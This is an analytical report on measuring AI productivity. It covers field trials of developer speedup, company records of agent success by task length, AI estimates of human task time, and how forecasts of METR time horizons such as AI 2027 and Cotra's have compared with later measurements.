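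Unfinished tasks also bias the results. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the work that would take longest by hand, the remaining times make working without AI look faster than it is. This mattered less in the first trial, because developers who finished all their assigned tasks were still 21% slower with AI.

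### Timing several agents at once

Some developers in the second trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, each on its own task, counting the full hour toward each task gives an assisted time of 60 minutes per task, while dividing the hour equally gives 20. This threefold difference comes entirely from how the time is counted, and it is larger than any effect in either trial.

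In a note on coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) measures human time by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counts once, however many agents the person was using. If a developer worked on three tasks in an hour and typed in four of its six windows, the tasks together took 40 minutes. This method avoids double counting, but it treats a five-second message the same as ten minutes of typing. It can also miss long stretches when someone reads the agents' code without replying.

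The note also argues that trials which assign tasks one at a time may understate the benefits of AI, because they leave little room for parallel work. Trials could instead randomise whole batches of tasks and record the total hours for each batch. Participants would not have to divide their recorded time between parallel tasks, but each batch would provide only one measurement, so the trial would need many more hours of work.

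### Work that people wouldn't do without AI

AI also changes which tasks people choose, so there is more than one correct answer to how much time it saves. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the speedup on the tasks people would do without AI (old tasks) from the speedup on those they do once they have it (new tasks). If $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ are the times for task type $j$ without and with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ are how many a person does before and after getting AI, then METR defines

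$$U_{\text{old}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j},\qquad U_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}.$$

For example, an engineer fixes eight bugs in an eight-hour day. AI cuts each fix from 60 minutes to 45 and the time to build a data dashboard from ten hours to one. The engineer now fixes eight bugs in six hours and builds two dashboards in the remaining two hours. The speedup on the old tasks is 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 28 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.5. If a dashboard is worth one and a half bug fixes, the value of the day's work has risen by a factor of only 1.4.

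Asking people how long their current work would have taken without AI overstates the time saved, even if they answer perfectly. Epoch AI treats savings calculated this way as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR's trials fix the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allow AI, so AI can't change the list afterwards. But developers write the list knowing that they may get AI for each task, so it probably falls between what they would choose to do without AI and what they would choose with it.

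METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about the effect of AI on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The dashboards would produce this pattern, so the higher speed figure isn't necessarily an error.

### Can people judge the time that AI saves?

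In the first trial, a small group of experts used early-2025 AI tools on code they knew very well. They expected to save time, didn't, and still believed afterwards that they had. The trial doesn't show how large other people's errors would be, or in which direction. Some comparisons within the trial depend on one or two people. The only developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had also had more than 50 hours' experience, and including his issues reduced the speedup for developers above that threshold to about zero.

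In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, developers made the opposite error and underestimated the speedup. Developers hired through the freelance site Upwork wrote a basic web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants estimated a gain of only about 35%. The task was small, self-contained and of a kind that AI tools handle well, whereas METR's developers worked in projects averaging more than a million lines of code.

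Across the two trials, people's estimates of the speedup ranged from 20% to 35%, while the measured effects ranged from a 19% slowdown to a 56% speedup. This suggests that people have a general opinion of AI tools and adjust it too little for the specific work, rather than that they always exaggerate. A sensible person who knew little about how the effect varies between settings would also give similar estimates in both trials. Two trials are weak evidence for this, particularly as their percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

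The error from METR's first trial, in 2025, also cannot be used to correct newer self-reports. Someone who reports working 3 times as fast is claiming to take 67% less time. After the trial, METR's developers overestimated their time saving by 39 percentage points, and subtracting this leaves a 28% saving, or a speed of 1.4 times. But they also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing by that leaves a speed of 2 times. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction, and the tools and respondents have changed since. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but admits that they may have overcorrected.

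A new trial would need to stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit for random assignment. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, but developers would then be working in unfamiliar code, where the first trial suggests AI helps more. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely heavily on AI would be even less willing to sign up.

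## Company records of AI success by task length

AI companies keep logs of the real work their staff give to AI agents. These logs cover far more tasks than any field trial. But nobody times a person doing the same tasks, so the companies have to estimate how long a person would have taken, or have an AI model estimate it.

### OpenAI's and Google's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 6 September, reports how often programming agents succeeded at tasks that the company's own researchers gave them from January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. Success rates generally rose over the period at several task lengths. In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with a revised method and these figures:

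| Estimated task length | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November report describes these as tasks that agents completed on their own. The September success rates also included tasks where a researcher had stepped in. Over six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If 40% of all 4-to-8-hour tasks succeeded and half of those successes needed help, agents would have finished 20% of the tasks alone. Joining the two reports' success rates into one series would therefore be a mistake.

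The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30% of outcomes were uncertain and half of the rest were successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Many of the uncertain cases may be failures, since a researcher who gives up on an agent might leave nothing in the log to show how the task ended.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The November report gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for research infrastructure.

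The length of a monitoring task is also hard to define. Someone who checks a training run for two minutes every half hour over an eight-hour day does about half an hour of work, but an estimator could reasonably call it an eight-hour task. A high success rate on "long" monitoring tasks may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can do eight hours of programming.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so the announcement could be true even if agents fail most 4-to-8-hour tasks when they work alone.

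OpenAI also counts agents' work in workdays, but its workdays measure how long the AI runs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October. An agent that runs for eight hours adds one workday to this total whether it fails or finishes a task that would take a person a month.

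*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts are becoming automated, with people still involved. Google released a chart of success by task length for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads the chart as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes.

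### How well an AI model estimates human time

The main test of AI-assigned task lengths is in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic took 1,000 tickets (written requests for work such as fixing a bug) from open-source software projects. The developers had recorded an estimate and the actual time for each one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the ticket's title and description and asked for an estimate in hours. In a second version, it first gave the model ten example tasks with their actual times.

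| Estimator | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers' own is fair for ranking tickets but not for estimating their lengths. The developers' estimates explain 45% of the variance in log time, while Claude's explain 21% (the squares of the log correlations). Knowing the developers' estimate reduces the standard deviation of a ticket's log time by 26%, and knowing Claude's reduces it by 11%.

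The developers had a large advantage because they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. The records may also overstate how well they forecast. A developer who estimated two hours might log two hours without checking a clock, or might stop polishing the work when the time is up.

Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, and Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as much more compressed than the developers'. Regression to the mean should make Claude's estimates look more compressed even if both sets are calibrated, because Claude's explain 21% of the variance and the developers' explain 45%. For tickets that took 16 times the typical duration, a calibrated estimator who explains 21% of the variance would give an average estimate of only 1.8 times the typical duration, while one who explains 45% would give 3.5 times. Testing whether Claude's compression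 is a real error requires the slope of tracked time on estimate, which depends on how widely Claude's estimates vary as well as on the correlation. Claude's overall tendency to estimate too high is a real error, though a user could correct it by dividing every estimate by the same number.

Anthropic infers that tasks may differ more in length than Claude's estimates suggest, which is almost certainly right for single tasks. Anthropic also suggests that the differences between occupations may be larger than reported, but this doesn't follow just from Claude's estimates for single tasks spanning too narrow a range. If the estimates are calibrated and take the occupation into account, their errors average out within each occupation on the log scale, and the differences between the occupations' averages are correct.

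Anthropic also tested whether Claude gave stable answers. On 1,800 conversations, estimates from differently worded prompts had log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This suggests that the wording matters little, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Because the estimates are so highly correlated, averaging them across several prompts would probably improve them very little.

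### Time savings from two estimates

Anthropic then used Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI and how long the user had spent with AI. The saving is the difference between the two times as a share of the time without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI, and the median saving was 84%. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) follows the same approach, but divides the time without AI by the time with it, so an 84% saving becomes a factor of about 6.

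The ticket test supports only half of this calculation, because it didn't check Claude's estimates of the time people spent with AI. Claude can't see what users do after the conversation ends. If a task would take 90 minutes by hand, an 84% saving means the user spent about 14 minutes. Another 20 minutes of checking and correcting the result would reduce the saving to 62%. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't count this time and that its estimates may therefore overstate the savings.

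Errors in the unassisted time matter just as much. If Claude's estimates of it were all double the true time, an 84% saving would be only 68%. Anthropic also uses the savings to project that current AI could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. That projection depends on the logarithm of the speedup. For a typical saving of 80%, the same error would halve the speedup from 5 to 2.5 and reduce its logarithm by 43%, which would lower the projection to about 1% a year.

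The estimated time saving also depends on who is assumed to do the task without AI. Anthropic's prompt specifies a competent professional with the necessary skills and all the relevant context, but many users have neither. Someone with no legal training might have needed days to write a document that would take a lawyer two hours, or might never have attempted it. The estimate compares that user's time with the lawyer's, not with what the user would otherwise have done.

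### The labour behind a speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public project in which contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that recent progress took about 16 hours of human labour for each 1% improvement.

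METR used two sources to estimate how many hours of work each 1% improvement in speed took. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together improved the speed by 9.8%. They recalled spending between 5 and 40 hours on each record and about 140 hours in total, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on each record from the code, discussion and timing logs, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with both estimates, the model's total was 37% lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to get 16 hours per 1%.

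The correction depends on six recollections, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The labour required could therefore be from about 11 to 26 hours per 1%, even if the contributors remembered their hours correctly. The model's estimates for individual records were only weakly related to the contributors' own. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change, for which the model's estimate was about 7 hours.

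An error like this is hard to avoid when estimating effort from finished work. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which leave little trace in the final code. Opus 4.6's estimates for whole submissions were consistent with its estimates for their separate parts (a correlation of 0.88), but both left out much of the time spent on failed ideas. The same error probably affects any AI model that estimates human time from a successful transcript, because the transcript shows only the approach that worked, not the ones a person would have tried first.

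The figure also depends on which hours count. One contributor, who set 18 records, estimated that he spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours per record, compared with the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Including those extra hours would roughly double his labour cost. The figure also leaves out the hours of people who tried but never set a record. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low for reasons like these.

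METR wanted the figure so that it could compare people and AI agents on the same budget. It defines an *expenditure horizon* as the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. At $150 an hour, the 16 hours of labour for a 1% improvement cost about $2,500, which gives Claude Opus 4.8 an expenditure horizon of $3,300. The horizon would be $120 if that labour cost $1,000 and $14,400 if it cost $10,000, so a tenfold difference in the assumed labour cost changes the horizon by a factor of 120.

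### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. He finds that these horizons are 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. He says the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates horizons by more than 100 times.

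He estimates the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Multiplying by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of about 9 hours, and the same calculation for Google gives about 6 hours.

OpenAI's two published bands support a figure as low as Naam's. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through October's two success rates has a slope of 0.46 per doubling of task length, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is extrapolated far below both bands, so it matches Naam's adjusted figure closely partly by luck.

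The gap is somewhat smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's 50% horizons are typically 4 to 6 times its 80% horizons, so a 9-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to about 35 to 53 hours at 50%. That is 16 to 24 times the 50% horizon from OpenAI's bands.

The conversion from ECI accounts for little of the difference. Naam gives METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as 4 hours, which is already 15 times the OpenAI figure. The conversion adds a factor of about two, some of which may reflect real progress since then.

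A larger problem is the uncertainty in the 80% horizon itself. Moss's re-analysis of METR's data lowered one model's 80% horizon by a factor of 19. Barry's re-analysis raised 80% horizons, which would widen Naam's gap.

#### Whose time the records use

The two scales may also refer to different people. Kwa and colleagues define METR's task lengths as those for someone who knows the field but has no context specific to the task. OpenAI's researchers have that context, so estimates of how long they would take should be much shorter. Naam accepts that experts could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would still leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1.

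A constant factor of ten is probably the wrong correction, though. If newcomers need a fixed 80 minutes to learn the code, as the contractor's time on the folder bug suggests, a task that takes an expert 16 minutes takes a newcomer 96. The benchmark horizon for OpenAI would then be 5.5 times too long, and the one for Google about 4 times too long. Learning the code at an AI company might take much longer than 80 minutes, which would shrink the gaps further.

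This correction works only if OpenAI's estimates describe an expert, but the September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimator had a newcomer in mind, correcting for context would be a mistake and the full gap would remain. OpenAI could find out whom the estimates describe by timing both its own researchers and skilled outsiders on a sample of the tasks.

Naam criticises the AI 2027 forecasters, but he credits them and METR with already acknowledging part of this problem, namely that benchmark times and real-world times could differ significantly.

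#### Unclear requests and noisy lengths

Benchmark tasks are well defined and easy to check, but Lee points out that people at work may not know exactly what needs doing and that their goals can change along the way. If some requests are impossible to fulfil as written, the 80% horizon shortens much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. At a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter and the 50% horizon only 1.3 times shorter. If 20% are impossible, the agent would have to succeed at all the others, and the fitted curve does not reach 100% at any length.

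Naam says his adjustment for such requests doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The adjustment makes sense for measuring what an agent can do, but a manager deciding how much to delegate also has to deal with the failures caused by vague instructions. A human colleague would also fail at some of these requests or ask questions, and the companies' success rates for agents don't show how often.

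Errors in the estimated lengths also make the 80% horizon too short. Suppose the estimates are calibrated, but real lengths vary around them with a standard deviation of $s$ doublings. A curve with a true slope of $b$ then appears to have a slope of about

$$b' \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+\pi b^2 s^2/8}}.$$

METR's estimated lengths imply that $s$ is about 1.6, and estimates based on short requests are probably noisier. With $s$ = 2 and $b$ = 0.6, the apparent slope is 0.48, close to the slope from OpenAI's October figures. The 50% horizon stays the same, but the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 1.5.

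After corrections for context and noise, the benchmark horizon would still be about two to five times OpenAI's. A stricter standard of success could easily explain the rest. METR's benchmark counts a task as done when the result passes an automatic check, but researchers need a result they can use. In the NanoGPT experiment, METR first re-ran the agents' solutions to confirm that they were faster, then asked the project's maintainer which changes he would accept. The changes he would accept made up only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. If people would accept only 60% of the solutions that pass METR's automatic checks, agents would have no 80% horizon by that standard.

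Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over that much work and expect a usable result four times out of five. But METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, because most of the gap could come from differences in what the two sets of numbers measure.

#### What researchers choose to delegate

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The two published bands give a mixed picture for a slightly longer period:

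| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold in these seven months. The 50% horizon's growth came fairly close to that, but the 80% horizon's did not.

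However, small errors can greatly change the estimated growth of the 80% horizon when the curve has only two points. If the March success rate on 4-to-8-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have started at under 6 minutes and grown about threefold. Naam's estimate should be steadier if it also uses OpenAI's results for shorter tasks.

The success rates can also change because researchers delegate different work. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring training runs, the kind of task with the 79% success rate, among the categories where use of agents had grown notably. Suppose a length band contained only monitoring and code for running finished models, and agents succeeded at the latter 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the band's success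 rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That rise is nearly as large as the increases OpenAI reported between March and October.

Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate and can hide progress. Retries lower the rate too if each session counts separately. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task needs five sessions on average, compared with 1.1 for a task with a 90% chance. If a researcher retries both until they succeed, about a third of the sessions are successes, although the average chance of success across the two tasks is 55%.

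OpenAI can't separate these effects from real changes in ability using the records alone. It could save a fixed sample of past requests, with the code as it stood at the time, and run every new model on them. People could also attempt some of these requests, which would replace the estimated task lengths with measured ones.

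## Forecasts of future time horizons and how they have fared

A time horizon forecast predicts how long a task the best AI systems will be able to handle by a given date, measured in human hours. Forecasters extend the line through METR's past measurements, build models in which progress speeds up, or give their own judgement. The forecasts are checked against METR's later measurements, but METR has changed its tasks, software and fitting method since many of these forecasts appeared.

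### Extending METR's trend line

METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time $D$. Starting from a model with horizon $h_0$ at date $t_0$, the forecast for date $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/D}.$$

On its measurements page, METR defends the exponential trend, a straight line on a log scale, because linear and hyperbolic growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off because growth hasn't visibly slowed, so small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast where growth will stop, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue.

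Forecasts depend heavily on the trend's starting year. In January 2026, METR gave doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold in a year. Even with the starting year fixed at 2023, METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to between 5-fold and 11-fold growth in a year.

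To score such a forecast, take Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which has a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. With a doubling time of 207 days (the "seven months" of METR's original trend), that is 1.67 doublings, so the forecast is 60 × 2^1.67 = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, so the forecast was 1.9 doublings too low. Other doubling times do better:

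| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Error in doublings | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | −1.9 | 10 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours | −0.9 | 36 hours |
| 4 months | 7.1 hours | −0.8 | 46 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours | +0.3 | 190 hours |

This is only weak evidence for the 131-day and 89-day figures, because METR published them a week before Opus 4.6 came out and they already reflected most of the progress they are used to forecast here. The four-month figure is a fairer comparison because people could have chosen it in early 2025. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* recalls that METR's original report mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six models. Thomas Kwa of METR also guessed three to four months, according to a commenter on *Interpreting the METR time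 horizons post*. The midpoint of his guess gives 9.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which is only a third of a doubling too low.

The measurements are uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the four-month forecast but not the seven-month one. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon were 106 minutes, the seven-month forecast would be 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Measurement error could therefore explain the seven-month forecast's miss only if METR had greatly underestimated the older model's horizon and greatly overestimated the newer one's. If the errors are independent, the miss is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that growth was faster than the seven-month trend.

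The 60-minute measurement also dates from before March 2026, when METR fixed the mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while the 12-hour measurement dates from after the fix. The miss would be 2.2 doublings using the earlier Opus 4.6 figure of about 14.5 hours, which is apparently the uncorrected value.

Another reason for caution about the fastest trends is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include models whose horizons grew through this range, so they may overstate how quickly horizons will grow beyond it. This doesn't affect the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, since both had horizons above 30 minutes.

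Kwa also guessed that performance on more realistic tasks would follow the seven-month doubling time. The OpenAI records allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, growth in the two published length bands amounts to a doubling every five months for the 50% horizon and roughly every year and a half for the 80% horizon. The first is faster than he guessed and the second is slower, but changes in what researchers delegate could explain much of either result.

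### Models in which progress speeds up

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its horizon forecasts are *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The main argument is that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have no upper limit on task length. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point become infinite, which cannot happen through steady doubling.

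Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this might happen. An hour of debugging is very hard to divide among several people because every step depends on the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the work while others carried it out, and together they might handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

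The difficulty lies in deciding how quickly the doublings should shorten. If the first doubling takes $D$ and each one after that takes a fraction $r$ less time than the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r},$$

and infinitely many take only $D/r$. Starting from a one-hour horizon with a first doubling time of four months:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to one working month (167 hours) | Time to one working year (2,000 hours) | Time to an infinite horizon |
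|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 months | 44 months | Never |
| 10% | 22 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 16 months | 18 months | 20 months |

The difference between 10% and 20% is hard to see in past data, because the two forecasts are only about a month apart after three doublings. But their dates for an infinite horizon are 20 months apart. In a comment on the post announcing the method, an author of METR's paper used this example to explain why the paper didn't include a superexponential forecast. He thought any choice would depend heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Ordinary extrapolation already gave dates for one-month tasks ranging from 2027 to 2029–2030, which he considered a rough guide to the uncertainty.

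The AI Futures Project's later model has the same problem. Changing only the parameter for how difficulty grows from one doubling to the next can move its forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A simplified version by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, has only eight parameters and forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumptions produce that date, but doesn't make those assumptions better supported.

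### Grading AI 2027

A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, read *AI 2027*'s superexponential line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and he couldn't see any model reaching eight times that within the year. METR published no 80% horizon that long in 2025. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published by the end of December, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The line was 3.2 doublings above that value.

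But the line looks much more accurate on when the horizon would reach four hours than on how long it would be on a given date. Naam gives a figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which would make *AI 2027* only a few months early. Some of the apparent ninefold jump from 27 minutes to four hours comes from changes in measurement, though. The 27 minutes came from METR's old suite and the old fitting method, which tended to make 80% horizons too short.

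The gap between the line and the measurements has since widened. Naam reads the original chart as predicting horizons of months by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. His conversion from Epoch's index gives a benchmark horizon of about 9 hours at 80% success. Two working months is about 330 hours, or about five doublings more. A few months of progress won't close that gap unless growth becomes much faster.

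This line belongs to a scenario with a fast takeoff, so it would be unfair to grade it as the forecasters' median. A scenario can be worth describing even if its authors think it has only a modest chance of happening. The miss shows that horizons haven't followed the fast path, but scoring how well the authors judged its probability would require the probabilities they gave to several paths.

*AI 2027* also made predictions for other measures. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that its path required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% when he wrote, so AI systems had made about half of the expected gain.

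The speed of AI research, however, may be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.) METR estimated that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario.

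That comparison is less secure than the one on horizons. It concerns one company, METR had to redact some of its evidence, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Still, *AI 2027* can overestimate how fast horizons grow while underestimating how fast research speeds up, since research speed may depend more on how people use AI systems than on the longest task a system can do alone.

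The same evidence counts against a more cautious forecast in *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, which expected progress to return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. The forecast attributed the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), which companies could scale up quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress there hasn't started to slow.

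### Asking people for a number

On 14 January, Cotra published her forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She extended the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised the estimate in case the recent acceleration was real.

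Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours three weeks later, and in March Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She considered the 12-hour figure very noisy, so she relied instead on the model's results on the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

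Her January forecast may turn out better than she thought. If horizons doubled every 207 days after Opus 4.6, they would reach 36 hours by the end of December, which is inside her range. To reach 100 hours by then, they would have to double every 108 days. On an interval score measured in doublings, where lower is better, her January range would score 1.4 if the result were 36 hours and 8.0 if it were 100 hours.

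The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked its panel in April and May 2026 to forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, nearly eight months before the deadline, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

How to judge the panel's forecast depends on when its members answered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so people who answered before 8 May were forecasting that the 80% horizon would more than double, and they were mainly wrong about how soon. Anyone who had seen the Mythos result and still answered 3 hours was forecasting almost no further progress in 2026.

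The medians will probably turn out too low either way. Even the seven-month doubling trend would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7 by the end of December, at least twice the panel's medians. The medians also don't show how much probability the forecasters gave to longer horizons. If the horizon exceeds 7 hours, a panel that gave that outcome a 30% chance should score much better than one that gave it 2%, even if both had the same median.

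Asking about the 80% horizon made this question easier to settle. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's headline chart requires success only half the time, which is a poor measure of reliability. He adds that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. This helps with forecasting because METR has many tasks around three or four hours long, where a model's 80% horizon might fall, while the same model's 50% horizon is at the edge of the suite. But 80% horizons depend more on how METR fits the curve. Naam's four hours and the 3 hours 6 minutes reported in May refer to the same model, but they would give different answers to the question "Will it exceed 3.5 hours?"

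### How the measurement can move

Changing the task suite can change whether an old forecast was right. GPT-5 was released 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a four-month doubling time predicts a time horizon 2.5 times as long. On METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, which gives a forecast of 142 minutes for GPT-5, close to the 138 METR measured. On Time Horizon 1.1, which differs mainly in its tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes and the forecast for GPT-5 is 152, half a doubling below the measured 214.

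The software that runs the tasks also matters, though less. METR ran its original tasks on both its old system, Vivaria, and its current one, Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old system and 164 on the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. Kinniment and colleagues changed the scale again in November by adding much longer tasks. A forecasting question written in the spring about "METR's time horizon" needs a rule for whether the November values count.

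METR says that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in September its measurements page named Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among those without horizons. Measuring a model normally takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR didn't add it to the chart until 4 February. Lee reports that it was then the leader, with about half the horizon of Opus 4.6. The answer to a question about the best model released in 2025 would be GPT-5.2's roughly six hours, but for the best value published in 2025 it would be Opus 4.5's five hours.

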